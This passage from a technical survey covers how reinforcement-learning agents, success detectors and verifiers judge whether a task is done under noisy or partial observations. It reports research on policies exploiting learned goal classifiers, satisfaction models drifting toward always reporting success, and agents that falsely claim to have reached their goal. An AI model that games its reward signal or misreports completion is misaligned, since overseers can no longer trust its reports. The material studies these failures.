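*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly the error grows even with a good sensor. An agent looks for coffee in a grid of 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. The sensor is right 99% of the time, but because so few cells have coffee, a detection has only a 65% chance of being correct. If the agent stays in the same cell for two more steps and gets the same reading each time, its belief that it has collected coffee rises to 96%.

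### Learning the machine from noisy labels

In all of these examples, the agent knows the reward machine. If it also has to learn the machine, a single wrong label can prevent it from doing so. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) uses an office laid out as a grid of two rows and five columns. The agent has to collect coffee in the second cell of the top row and take it to the office in the fourth cell of the bottom row, while avoiding obstacles in the second and third cells of the bottom row.

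If the sensor falsely reports an obstacle in the fourth cell of the top row, two routes produce the same labels: coffee, nothing, obstacle, office. After collecting the coffee, the agent moves to the third cell of the top row. From there it can reach the office through the wrongly labelled cell, which earns a reward of 1, or through the real obstacle below, which earns 0. A reward machine always gives the same reward for the same sequence of labels, so no reward machine can fit both routes.

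Some wrong labels are harmless. For example, if the task accepts either coffee or water, a sensor that mistakes water for coffee makes no difference.

Verginis and colleagues have the agent learn the labels, the machine and the policy together. The agent keeps a probability that each proposition is true in each cell, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every sensor reading. It treats a proposition as true if its probability is at least 0.5. When an episode's rewards do not match the current machine, the algorithm searches for the smallest machine that fits all the mismatched episodes so far. When the beliefs about the labels have changed enough, it discards the machine, the stored episodes and the policy, and starts again.

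Because each belief is about a cell, a second visit to the coffee cell adds evidence about whether that cell has coffee, rather than counting as a separate chance that the agent has found some. This prevents the error that IBU makes in *Gold Mining*. The update still treats every reading as independent, so the agent can count a sensor error twice if it affects two readings. The method also assumes that a proposition's truth in a given place doesn't change, which would not hold for a key that somebody can move.

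Verginis and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the best one if the estimated labels eventually become correct and the episodes are long enough. The required length is 2^(n+1) × (m + 1) − 1 steps, where n is the number of cells and m is the number of machine states. For the ten-cell office and its four-state machine, this is 10,239 steps, and each extra cell doubles it. Their experiments used floor plans of houses and episodes of at most 1,000 steps, so the proof does not cover them.

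In one set of experiments, agents had to visit a bedroom or office and then the kitchen. The agents that updated their beliefs all converged after a similar number of training steps, whether their sensor's error rates came from a neural network or were random. Without updates, the search for a machine took so long on 12 of the 75 floor plans that Verginis and colleagues left those plans out. However, the simulated sensor made errors at the rates the agent assumed, so these results do not show what happens when an agent is wrong about its sensor's error rates.

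Parac and colleagues accept that some labels will stay wrong. Their method, Prob-IRM, draws ten possible label sequences for each episode from the sensor probabilities. It then searches for a machine that explains most of these sequences, with one penalty for each unexplained sequence and another for complexity. The method can therefore leave an unlikely sequence unexplained instead of building a larger machine to fit it. The agent uses IBU to track its state in the learned machine.

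Parac and colleagues' method assumes that the agent always knows for certain whether an episode has ended and whether it ended in success, for example because a person supervising the training tells it. The agent still has to work out which events led to success.

With one noisy sensor (two in one of the tasks), Prob-IRM generally matched agents given a correct, hand-written machine, although it usually needed more training. With sensors at 80% confidence, agents did well when they had to visit up to three places in order, worse with four and very poorly with five. If each necessary detection is right 80% of the time, all three are right in 51% of episodes but all five in only 33%, so the learner has few examples of success without detection errors.

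Parac and colleagues report that double-counting had little practical effect in their experiments. Accumulated errors did matter in one test, where every relevant sensor was noisy. Their program ends an episode once the agent's belief that the task is over reaches 0.5. In this test, small probabilities of success added up at each step and could end an episode before the agent had delivered any coffee. The learned machine did better than the correct one because its belief in success grew more slowly.

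A learned machine can also leave out part of the goal. Suppose the goal is to fetch a key and then open a door. If the door is always locked during training and only the key opens it, every successful episode ends with an open door, and the simplest machine that fits those episodes contains only "opens the door". If the door is later left unlocked, the agent would count the goal as met when it opens the door, even if it never fetched the key.

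### An agent that chooses its goals and declares them done

A reward machine fixes the parts of a task in advance. The framework in *The goal-directed frame for general agents* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2026) leaves more to the agent. According to Murphy's summary in *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL* (2026), the agent chooses its actions, which goal to pursue, and when to declare that goal finished, all to earn reward from the environment. *Subjective functions* (2025) similarly has an agent alternate between choosing a goal state and pursuing it.

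Nangue Tasse and colleagues assume that the agent observes the full true state, so whether it has met a goal is a fact it can check. Murphy's September 2026 note extends the framework to partial observability. Each step works as follows:

1. The agent has a current goal g and an internal state z, which summarises its history. The internal state can be a belief or the hidden state of a recurrent network.
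2. It chooses an action a and a done decision d. Setting d to 1 declares that this action completes the goal.
3. The environment returns an observation and a reward r, and the agent updates z.
4. A satisfaction model uses the old and new internal states, the action and the observation to estimate σ, the probability that the agent has met the goal.
5. If d is 0, the agent keeps its goal. If d is 1, it chooses a new one on the basis of z.

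Unlike a stop action, a done decision ends only the current goal, not the episode. The agent also makes it before seeing the result of its action, so an agent that presses the lamp's switch with d = 1 declares success without knowing whether the press worked. To check first, it has to press with d = 0, look at the result, and set d = 1 on a later action.

A designer can split a task such as "fetch the key, then open the door" into two goals in a row. If the agent wrongly declares the first goal done, it may still recover, because Murphy keeps the internal state when the goal changes. An agent that later sees the key on the floor can choose to fetch it again. Alternatively, the designer can treat the whole task as one goal and include the reward machine's state in the hidden state.

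The satisfaction model also determines the penalty for a wrong declaration. When d is 0, the agent's internal reward is simply r. When d is 1, it is

σr + (1 − σ)r_min

where r_min is the lowest possible reward. With the lamp's values of r = 1 and r_min = −2, declaring after a "bright" reading, at a σ of 0.947, earns 0.84. This is the correct expected reward as long as σ is accurate. If the agent counts three identical frames separately, σ rises to 0.997 and the internal reward to 0.99, although the lamp is no more likely to be on. Overconfidence therefore weakens the penalty meant to discourage false success reports.

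In Murphy's basic version, this penalty shapes the agent's estimates of how well it can achieve each goal, while the policy learns only from the environment's reward. Murphy also allows the designer to train the policy on the internal reward, but that version needs a safeguard. Because r is never below r_min, a higher σ never lowers the internal reward for a declaration. If the same objective could adjust the satisfaction model, training would therefore push the model towards reporting success regardless of the evidence.

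The satisfaction model therefore needs its own training target, which Murphy calls Y. In simulation, Y can come from the true state. Otherwise it may come from hindsight or from some observable proof of success. If the agent has a belief over true states, Murphy suggests a belief-weighted target:

Y = Σ b(x, x′) P(the step from x to x′ meets g)

The sum covers all pairs of earlier and later true states, x and x′, and b(x, x′) is the probability of each pair given the history up to and including the new observation. For a goal that depends only on the later state, Y equals b(G), the agent's belief that its goal is met. After one "bright" reading of the lamp, the model would learn to output 0.947. Errors in the belief carry over to the target, so if the belief double-counts the frames, the model would learn to output 0.997.

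Murphy warns that the model learns nothing if its own output σ serves as the target Y. The training penalty has the same form as the one that trains a memory to predict goal status, so it is smallest when σ equals Y. If Y is a fixed copy of σ, the penalty is already at its minimum and training leaves the model unchanged. If training can move Y along with σ, the result is worse, because the penalty falls to zero as σ approaches 0 or 1, and the model would become certain without new evidence.

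The done decisions can also become meaningless. Murphy notes that without a constraint on how long goals last, the agent may set d to 1 at every step, so that every goal lasts one step, or never set it to 1. Possible remedies include a minimum duration, a penalty for choosing a new goal, and a prior over goal durations.

The designer must also decide whether the value of pursuing a goal includes what happens after the agent declares that goal done. In the simpler of Murphy's two formulations, it does not. An agent might then fetch the key by jumping into a pit it cannot leave, because being trapped does not lower the value of having the key. The other formulation adds the value of the best goal the agent could pursue next, so the agent favours a route to the key from which it can still reach the door.

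Murphy reports no experiments, so it is unknown how accurate a satisfaction model trained this way would be, or whether limiting the length of goals would keep the agent from declaring a goal met too early.

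## Can a separate model judge success from images?

Murphy's satisfaction model is part of the agent and uses the agent's internal state. Developers more often use a separate model, called a success detector, which judges from images of an attempt whether the goal has been met. A detector can use cameras that the agent lacks, and many agents can share one detector. But a blocked view or a gap too small to see can mislead a detector as well as an agent, because both rely on observations.

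### How developers build and use a detector

Developers usually collect recordings of attempts, label each one as a success or a failure, and train a network to predict the label from the images and the written instruction. The network outputs a score, and an attempt counts as a success if its score passes a threshold.

A detector mainly supplies the reward during training, so a robot can practise outside a simulator, and signals to a deployed agent whether to stop or try again. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) add in *FailBench* that researchers also use detectors to rank policies and filter training data, and typically treat the detectors' outputs as correct.

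The older alternative was to measure the true state with extra sensors. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) cites robots that learned to open doors with a motion sensor on the handle, and others whose designers put every relevant object on scales. Such sensors take time to set up for each task, and they hardly work for rope, cloth or food.

### What a verdict is worth

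A detector's sensitivity is the share of real successes it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of failures it accepts. Suppose a policy succeeds in 10% of its attempts, and a detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. In 1,000 attempts, the detector accepts 95 of the 100 successes and 45 of the 900 failures, so only 95 of its 140 acceptances, or 68%, are correct. That share would rise to 95% if the policy succeeded half the time and fall to 16% if it succeeded 1% of the time.

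A belief of 0.68 is just above the lamp agent's threshold of 2/3. With the higher threshold of 5/6, the agent could declare success on this verdict alone only if the false-positive rate fell to about 2%.

The same correction applies to scores. Suppose a detector learned from equal numbers of successes and failures, and its scores are accurate probabilities for that mixture. A score of 0.9 then means the odds of success are 9 to 1. For a policy that succeeds 10% of the time, the designer must multiply these odds by 1/9, which gives a belief of 0.5. To reach a belief of 2/3, the agent needs a score of about 0.95. The required score falls as the policy improves.

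Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. Suppose the agent runs the detector at each of 100 steps and stops at the first "success" verdict. If the errors are independent, an attempt that never succeeds still has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4% chance of at least one false alarm. Nearly every attempt then ends with a "success" verdict, so the verdict hardly raises the agent's belief above the original 10%. To keep the chance of a false alarm across all 100 steps at 5%, the false-positive rate at each step would have to be about 0.05%.

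*Screenshots Are Not State* (2026) applies the same formula to the opposite mistake, in which a checker for a computer-use agent aborts a harmless run. The remedy is to run the checker only at the few steps that commit the agent to something. With K checks, each with error rate α, the total risk is at most Kα. Three checks at 5% carry a risk of about 14%. An agent deciding when to stop could likewise run its detector only when it has reason to think it has finished, for instance after its gripper releases an object. Its "success" verdicts would also be right more often, 95% of the time if the goal is met at half of those moments.

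Another option is to wait for several positive verdicts in a row, as the robot model Mem-0 does. If errors are independent, requiring two in a row over 100 steps cuts the risk of a false alarm from 99% to 21%, and requiring three cuts it to about 1%. But errors tend to recur across consecutive frames, so the real reduction is usually smaller.

*E-valuator* (2025) uses sequential hypothesis testing, which is designed for repeated checks, to limit the chance of flagging a successful run as failed. At each step, a standard test of this kind multiplies a running product by the probability of the new score in a failing run, divided by its probability in a successful one, given the earlier scores. In a successful run, the product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long the run lasts. The same method can limit false success reports if the two cases are swapped.

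### Goal classifiers and their exploitation

These calculations use a fixed false-positive rate. When the detector supplies the reward, however, training changes that rate because it reinforces whatever behaviour the detector scores highly.

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) studied goal classifiers, which learn from examples of the finished state, in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*. The user provides these examples and does not need to demonstrate how to reach that state. The simplest method trains a classifier to separate the examples from states that a random policy reaches, then uses its output as the reward. But a random policy never reaches most states, so the classifier's output for those states is largely arbitrary. A policy in training can find one of these states that scores high and keep returning to it.

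Their method, VICE, keeps updating the classifier:

1. The current policy acts and records the states it reaches.
2. The classifier learns to separate the user's examples from these new states.
3. The policy learns from the updated reward, and the cycle repeats.

If the policy finds a state that wrongly earns a high score, that state soon enters the training data as a negative example, but so do real successes. Once the policy's states match the user's examples, the classifier can't distinguish them and outputs 0.5, which an agent can't use to decide whether to stop. Fu and colleagues account for this by separating the learned probability of success from the policy's action probabilities.

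The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs, when the objective was to meet the goal at every step.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | Reward for truly being in the goal region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point moving through a maze, seen from above | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot walking to a spot | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Robot arm pushing a cylinder | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

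On the last two tasks, agents trained with VICE even outperformed agents trained on the true reward, which is 0 everywhere outside the goal region. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's score, which rises gradually as the agent approaches the goal, guiding it there.

They also let the designer ask for the goal to be met at least once. If the classifier gives a probability p of success at the current step, the probability of success now or later is

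p + (1 − p) × (probability of success later)

Like independent belief updating, this formula can count the same evidence repeatedly. If an agent stays for 100 steps in a state that the classifier scores at 5%, the formula gives a 99.4% probability of success. With this objective and a fixed classifier, the four-legged robot finished 3.93 metres from the goal on average, although it had started 3 metres away.

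In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) had a person label some of the robot's images. At fixed intervals, the robot shows the user the image that the classifier has scored highest since the last query, and the user marks it as a success or a failure. This worked better than asking about the images the classifier was least sure of. The policy is trained to get high scores, so the harmful errors are false positives, which are always among the high-scoring images.

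Real robots learned to push a mug onto a coaster, put a book on a shelf and drape a cloth over an object in one to four hours. In each run, the user judged 25 to 75 images, roughly 0.1% of those the robot collected. However, the user judges from the robot's image, so this method does not correct errors caused by the view. For example, if the mug hides the edge of the coaster, the user also has to guess whether the robot succeeded.

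### Exact matching of a goal image

Lin and colleagues avoided a learned reward. They first tested which kind of reward error harms learning more, using a simulated arm that had to reach a point. When they turned a large share of the positive rewards into negative ones, the arm still learned the task. When they turned negative rewards into positive ones, performance fell sharply. Missed successes slow learning, but the agent can still learn from the ones that are rewarded, whereas a false positive trains it to go to the wrong place. A detector that supplies reward should therefore have a high threshold, even if it misses many successes.

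Lin and colleagues give the agent a reward of +1 if its camera image is identical to the goal image and −1 otherwise. In a continuous world, no two images are identical, so this reward alone would always be −1. They therefore use hindsight relabelling, which changes the goal of a recorded step afterward. If the robot was trying to straighten a rope and bent it instead, the algorithm can treat the image of the bent rope as the goal, and the step then earns +1. The agent still learns from the step which action leads to which image.

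The algorithm relabels 45% of the steps with the image the agent reached next, which gives a positive reward. It relabels another 45% with an image from later in the episode and leaves 10% unchanged. It also discards steps with a reward of −1 when the agent's estimate of future reward suggests it has reached the goal, because these are probably missed successes.

In a simulated rope-pushing task, this method performed nearly as well as an agent whose reward was computed from the true state. Agents with three kinds of learned reward failed, and Lin and colleagues report that these agents exploited states that scored highly even though the goal was not met.

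Exact matching has no false positives only if each image comes from one true state. Lin and colleagues assume this, but a narrow first-person view breaks the assumption. For example, if the goal photograph of the finished ball-and-box room faces west, with both objects behind the camera, an agent can match it exactly while the ball and box are in the wrong places.

Researchers now also use relabelling with written goals. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a robot's failed attempts at a task it cannot yet do, relabels them with tasks the robot did accomplish, and trains it on the relabelled attempts. This depends on a correct description of what the robot did, so the method still has to judge what each attempt accomplished.

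### Success as a question about a video

A goal classifier handles one task. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, built detectors for many tasks by treating success as a question about a video. They started from Flamingo, a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. The detector receives eight frames from a clip of about seven seconds and a question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?"

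To make the training data, people watched whole attempts and marked the moment of success. The researchers then cut each attempt into clips. In general, the right answer for a clip is "yes" if the task is complete when the clip ends and "no" otherwise, including when the robot has undone its work. The researchers trained the parts of Flamingo that process images and left its language model unchanged.

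They compared this detector with specialised detectors that other teams designed for each setting. The table gives balanced accuracy, and each range covers three gear sizes.

| Test | Specialised detector | Flamingo detector |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated house, new attempts | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| Simulated house, new tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% |
| Real robot inserting gears, usual camera | 98.0–99.1% | 94.4–96.0% |
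| Real robot inserting gears, camera moved to the back | 50.9–78.0% | 89.7–91.0% |
| Real robot inserting gears, extra objects in view | 71.8–88.8% | 90.6–96.1% |

People score only about 88% in the simulated house because they sometimes disagree with one another. The specialised gear detectors did better than the Flamingo detector under familiar conditions, but when the camera moved, two of the three fell almost to chance, while the Flamingo detector lost only about five points. Flamingo's wider training may explain the smaller drop, although the two designs also differ in many other ways.

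For the simulated house, Du and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the detector answered "yes" for any clip, so each additional clip adds another chance of a false positive. If the false-positive rate were 5% and errors were independent, a failed attempt of ten clips would have a 40% chance of being counted as a success. For the gears, they required a "no" for the first clip and a "yes" for the last. This works because all that matters is whether the gear is in place at the end.

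They also trained a detector on videos from cameras that people wore while cooking, cleaning or gardening. It scored 99% on its training clips and 62% on new ones. This gap is probably due more to poor generalisation than to the cameras' narrow view. The negative examples in the test were the seconds before a person completed the action, so the detector had to distinguish unfinished actions from completed ones. The test did not include ordinary failures.

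### Vision-language models as judges of robots

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a detector's accuracy matters for learning. Its detectors watch a whole attempt and give a progress score from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). In simulation, robots trained on learned progress scores did almost as well as robots trained on the true reward, while those trained on learned success-or-failure verdicts did clearly worse. Robots also tended to perform better when the progress detector used to train them was more accurate on recorded attempts (correlation 0.83).

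Most robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues created artificial examples of failure. For example, they kept a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot but changed the instruction to "clean the pot". They also cut successful videos short. Without these artificial failures, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale.

They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks with different sources of reward, and ran 20 trials of each result.

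| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the robot before this training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward 8B ranked first of 22 models on the benchmark that Lee and colleagues built, but it did much worse in an outside test. Navasardyan and colleagues collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. About half were failures, and three quarters of those failures occurred naturally. RoboReward 8B reached a balanced accuracy of 0.62, compared with 0.68 for the general-purpose model it was built from. Part of the drop may be because RoboReward was trained to give one of five grades, while the test requires a judgment of success or failure.

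But none of the five specialised detectors in this test beat the model it came from. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar result. After training on 52,598 recordings, the RoboJev detector had a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on new attempts by a familiar type of robot. On robots and laboratories it had not seen, its AUROC was 0.890, while the base model without this training scored 0.900. Developers should therefore test a detector on a new robot before using it there.

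Published accuracy can also mislead when most of the attempts in the test set are failures. The detector RoboFAC-7B had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. In the balanced test by Navasardyan and colleagues, which included 30 failures and 30 successes from the same source, it labelled all 30 failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the successes as failures.

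The best of the 13 detectors, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, though it dates from 2025 and newer models may do better. Results depended mostly on what the detector had to see. Detectors did well when success meant that an object had visibly moved, and poorly when it depended on contact, such as whether a gripper had closed on something. On precise assembly, no model scored above 0.60. A majority vote of the three best detectors raised the overall score only from 0.76 to 0.78.

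Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning written by Gemma 4 31B, a strong model, and found that the model often identified the doubtful point but still answered "success". In one case, an apple fell on its way to a bowl and did not appear in any later frame, but the model's reasoning described it as being in the bowl. The reasoning for wrong answers was 28% longer on average than the reasoning for right ones, perhaps because hard cases prompt more of it.

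Other models are more likely to miss successes than to accept failures. *OSCAR*, a 2026 paper on simulating robots with generated video, used GPT-5 as its judge and checked it against human labels for 100 real attempts. GPT-5 accepted only 10% of the failures but missed about a third of the successes.

Some recent results look much better. *TOPReward* (2026) judges success from the probabilities a vision-language model assigns to possible answers, such as "yes" and "no", without extra training. On 279 attempts, it separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.965. But an agent needs a threshold to turn scores into verdicts, and a detector that ranks attempts well can still misclassify many of them if its threshold was set for a different robot.

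### Camera position, occlusion and extra views

A second camera can reveal what the first one misses, but only if the detector combines the views correctly. In one attempt that Navasardyan and colleagues describe, a robot had to pick up some grapes, but its gripper never closed. From one camera, the grapes appeared to be between the jaws. Two other cameras showed them still on the table, but the model answered "success" even though it received all three views.

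The best camera position depends on the task. *ROVER* (2025) compared cameras for judging a robot's progress and found that every method did best with the narrow view from the robot's wrist. Accuracy was lower with fixed cameras to the left and right, probably because the arm sometimes hid the object or the gripper.

*UniviewVLA* (2026) shows how much an extra view can help the robot's own policy, although it did not test detectors. On six simulated tasks with important objects hidden, success rose from 40.0% with two cameras to 66.3% with three. A policy with two real cameras, plus views generated by a model that predicts how the scene looks from other positions, reached 73.3%. The generated views add no new observations, so this gain must come from better use of the existing images and of patterns learned in training.

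Sometimes the evidence is in the image but takes up very little of it. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash mark the region needed to judge the outcome, then judge the video cropped to that region. Average balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. On precise assembly, the score rose only from 0.567 to 0.591. A crop cannot show whether two parts touch if one hides the point of contact. Four of the 14 sources also recorded force or sound, which might help in such cases, but the researchers did not test this.

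### Verifiers for computer-use agents

Computer-use agents operate software through its screens. Researchers call the success detectors for these agents "verifiers." A screenshot is a partial observation of the computer, so it may show an edited document but not whether the agent saved it.

*Screenshots Are Not State* states the resulting limit formally. If the same screen can appear after both successful and failed runs, a verifier that sees only that screen and sometimes accepts it will sometimes accept a failure. A better image model can't fix this. To avoid accepting failures without rejecting every run with that screen, the verifier needs another source of information that depends on the outcome even when the screen is the same.

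Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built a verifier that gathers its own evidence. After the agent's attempt ends, the verifier explores the computer, writes a list of requirements and checks them one by one. It can take new screenshots, read files and query databases. It may use the agent's report that it has finished to decide where to look, but not as proof that a requirement is met. If the verifier still lacks enough evidence, it abstains.

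On a set of phone tasks, VeriCUA accepted 7.7% of failed runs as successful, compared with 15.4% for the same language model judging from screenshots. On desktop tasks, the figures were 13.9% and 27.9%. VeriCUA reached a decision in 82% of the phone runs, and 95% of those decisions were right. It reached a decision in 78% of the desktop runs, and 89% of those were right. Developers can leave the undecided runs out of the training data or send them to a person for review.

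Often, a verifier has only a recording of the agent's run. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that it should then search every screenshot, because decisive evidence may appear briefly in the middle of a long run. But a model that receives all the images at once can easily overlook the important one. Their Universal Verifier scores every screenshot's relevance to each requirement, then examines the most relevant ones for each requirement separately.

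The two teams disagree about when to write the requirements. Rosset and colleagues write them from the task alone, because a model that has seen the run tends to fit the requirements to what the agent did. Sun and colleagues look at the computer first, because an instruction such as "save the note" does not specify where the application stores notes. To limit the risk of fitting the requirements to the run, they make a requirement mandatory only if the instruction itself justifies it.

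An agent's measured success rate can depend heavily on the verifier. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks, the agent Fara-7B had a success rate of 74.6% according to the benchmark's own verifier and 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier. Human judges also miss failures. When Rosset and colleagues showed them the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the judges changed 16.6% of their verdicts on outcomes, nearly always from success to failure.

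The last two columns of the table show the share of "success" verdicts that would be correct if the agent succeeded 50% or 10% of the time, based on published error rates and the earlier base-rate calculation. VeriCUA's abstentions count as "failure" verdicts.

| Judge and test | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Right at 50% success | Right at 10% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, robot videos (*OSCAR*) | 66% | 10% | 87% | 42% |
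| Screenshot judge, desktop tasks (Sun and colleagues) | 75% | 28% | 73% | 23% |
| VeriCUA, desktop tasks (Sun and colleagues) | 71% | 14% | 84% | 36% |
| WebVoyager's verifier, internal web tasks (Rosset and colleagues) | 76% | 45% | 63% | 16% |
| Universal Verifier, internal web tasks (Rosset and colleagues) | 68% | 1% | 99% | 88% |
| Universal Verifier, outside web tasks (Rosset and colleagues) | 69% | 8% | 90% | 49% |

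The calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same when the agent changes. A weak agent may fail in more obvious ways, which would make its failures easier to catch.

The Universal Verifier's two rows differ mainly in the false-positive rate, which is 1% on the internal tasks and 8% on the outside tasks. The outside tasks are the fairer test because Rosset and colleagues used the internal tasks to develop the verifier, while a separate company's annotators labelled the outside ones. For an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, the higher rate means that about half of the "success" verdicts are wrong, instead of about one in eight.

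## How often do navigation agents stop in the wrong place?

Unlike a verifier, which judges an attempt it didn't make, a navigation agent usually has to judge whether it has arrived. Since 2018, the main navigation tests have counted an episode as a success only if the agent itself ends it near the goal. Their results are therefore the longest record of how often trained agents are wrong about whether they have finished.

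### Why agents must signal their arrival

In some early tests, the program ended the episode as soon as the agent came close enough to the goal, much as MiniGrid does. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, advised against this because an agent could succeed by stumbling on its goal without recognising it. They recommended giving the agent a "done" action. The evaluator measures the agent's distance from the goal when it takes this action, and the agent fails if it never does. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) applied the same rule to searches for named objects.

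The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent stops within a set distance of the goal, measured along the shortest walkable path. This distance, the success radius, is often 0.36 m for goals given as coordinates, 1 m for objects and 3 m for route instructions, so rates from different tasks are not comparable.

Anderson and colleagues also defined success weighted by path length, or SPL. Over N episodes, it is

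SPL = (1 ÷ N) Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ ÷ max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

where Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path and pᵢ is the length of the agent's path. On a 10 m route, a 2 m detour to check the goal lowers a successful episode's score from 1 to 0.83. SPL therefore puts a small penalty on looking, as in the lamp example.

Neither measure penalises a wrong stop more than running out of time. In the earlier threshold formula, this means r = 1 and c = 0, so to maximise its success rate, an agent should stop when its belief that it has arrived is at least v, its chance of success if it continues. Near the step limit, v approaches 0 and the agent should stop wherever it is.

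A wrong stop can be a sensible guess. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) compares agents' final self-assessments with their true distance from the goal. One agent searched the hallways, guessed, and stopped 18.5 m away, but acknowledged that it had not reached the goal. Another claimed success 4 m from its goal, just outside the 3 m success radius. Both count as failures, but only the second agent falsely said it had succeeded.

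### What oracle success measures

Many researchers also report oracle success, the share of episodes in which the agent was within the success radius at any point, whether or not it stopped there. If 62 of 100 episodes are oracle successes and 53 are successes, the agent reached the goal area but did not stop there in nine episodes. Researchers use this difference to measure how often agents misjudge whether they have arrived.

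The difference also includes other failures. An agent on the wrong route may cross the radius by chance, and an agent that recognises the goal may get stuck or run out of steps before it can stop. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026) points out that oracle success does not record when the agent entered the radius or why it later ended up elsewhere.

The difference also leaves out every agent that stops before it reaches the goal. An agent that always stops on its first step, far from the goal, has a difference of zero. *SCOPER* (2026) notes the same limit when researchers look for missed completions in logged episodes, because they cannot tell from the log whether an agent that stopped early would have finished the task.

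### Going to a coordinate

In the simplest task, the agent gets a goal coordinate relative to its starting point, such as 8 m ahead and 3 m to the left. Nothing marks the spot, so the agent cannot confirm its arrival by sight. If a sensor gives its exact position, it only has to compare that position with the goal coordinate.

Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues report in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* (2021) that agents succeeded in 99.6% of episodes when they had exact positions and noise-free cameras and motors. The same agents succeeded in 0.3% of episodes with realistic noise and no position sensor.

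Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022) separated these two changes in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* Their agent succeeded in 99.8% of episodes with noisy cameras and motors as long as it had its exact position. They then replaced the position sensor with visual odometry, in which a network estimates each movement from the images before and after it. The errors in these estimates accumulate. For example, a heading error of 3° puts an agent 0.52 m off course after a straight 10 m, which is outside the 0.36 m radius.

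The table compares two of their odometry networks with exact positions, using the same navigation policy in all three rows. The progress score replaces success in SPL with the fraction of the starting distance that the agent covered.

| Source of position | Success | Progress score | Average final distance from goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic odometry network | 64.0% | 0.73 | 0.58 m |
| Larger network with ten times the data and other improvements | 96.0% | 0.76 | 0.20 m |
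| Exact position | 99.8% | 0.77 | 0.16 m |

With the basic network, the agent succeeded a third less often, but its progress score hardly changed, so many of the extra failures must have been stops just outside the radius. The policy had trained only with exact positions, so nothing in its training taught it to allow for errors in its position.

On a real robot, Partsey and colleagues' agent covered 92% of the distance to the goal on average but succeeded in only one of nine runs. They thought stopping within the success radius was the hardest part.

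Newer results show that estimating position is not always the main difficulty. *LoGoPlanner* (2025) tested robots on routes of 4 to 10 m through cluttered simulated homes. An older planner, ViPlanner, succeeded in 44% of episodes when it got its position from visual odometry and 45% when it got it from the simulator. Odometry has little time to drift on such short routes, and obstacles probably cause most of the failures. LoGoPlanner, which estimates its own position as part of planning, succeeded in 57%.

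Position can matter much more for drones. In *Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation* (2026), a drone starts at an unknown position and has to reach a known point using its camera and an old aerial map. It keeps many weighted guesses about where it is and flies straight towards the goal. It succeeded in 91% of episodes when the ground had changed little since the map was made and 60% when it had changed a lot, compared with 76% and 36% for the best reinforcement learning agent. Four methods that steered the drone to reduce its uncertainty did not help. The paper's analysis predicts this, because steering only changes which terrain the drone sees, while the accuracy of its guesses depends on how distinctive that terrain is and how outdated the map is.

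### Finding a named object

An agent searching for an object, such as a towel, has to recognise it and judge its distance. In *StopWatch*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to copy an expert's searches and tested it on object categories that had never been goals in training. The agent came within 0.25 m of a goal in 76% of episodes but succeeded in only 52%.

The policy was then given a short text before each action, listing the objects actually in view and the true distance to the goal. Success rose by 37 points to 89%, and failures after reaching the goal fell from 24% to 5% of episodes. The agent made no wrong stops, and all its remaining failures were timeouts. The drop in failures after arrival accounts for 19 of the 37 points. The other 18 came from episodes in which the agent had not previously come within 0.25 m of a goal, so the gap between the rate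 of reaching a goal and the rate of success understates how much the missing information matters.

Liu and colleagues trace the problem to the demonstrations. The expert explores in the same way for every category, so the agent can search for a new object as well as a familiar one. But each demonstration contains only one stop, at the end, and the agent has to learn from these stops what a goal looks like and how close to it the agent must be.

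Reinforcement learning agents showed similar failures earlier. *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectNav* (2021) describes 125 failures in 300 episodes, which the researchers sorted by hand. The agent had exact labels for everything in its view, so it did not have to recognise objects itself. Many failures were still failures of exploration, such as circling the same rooms, but three kinds occurred at or near the goal:

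- **Detection:** the goal was in view, but the agent did not notice it or did not manage to reach it.
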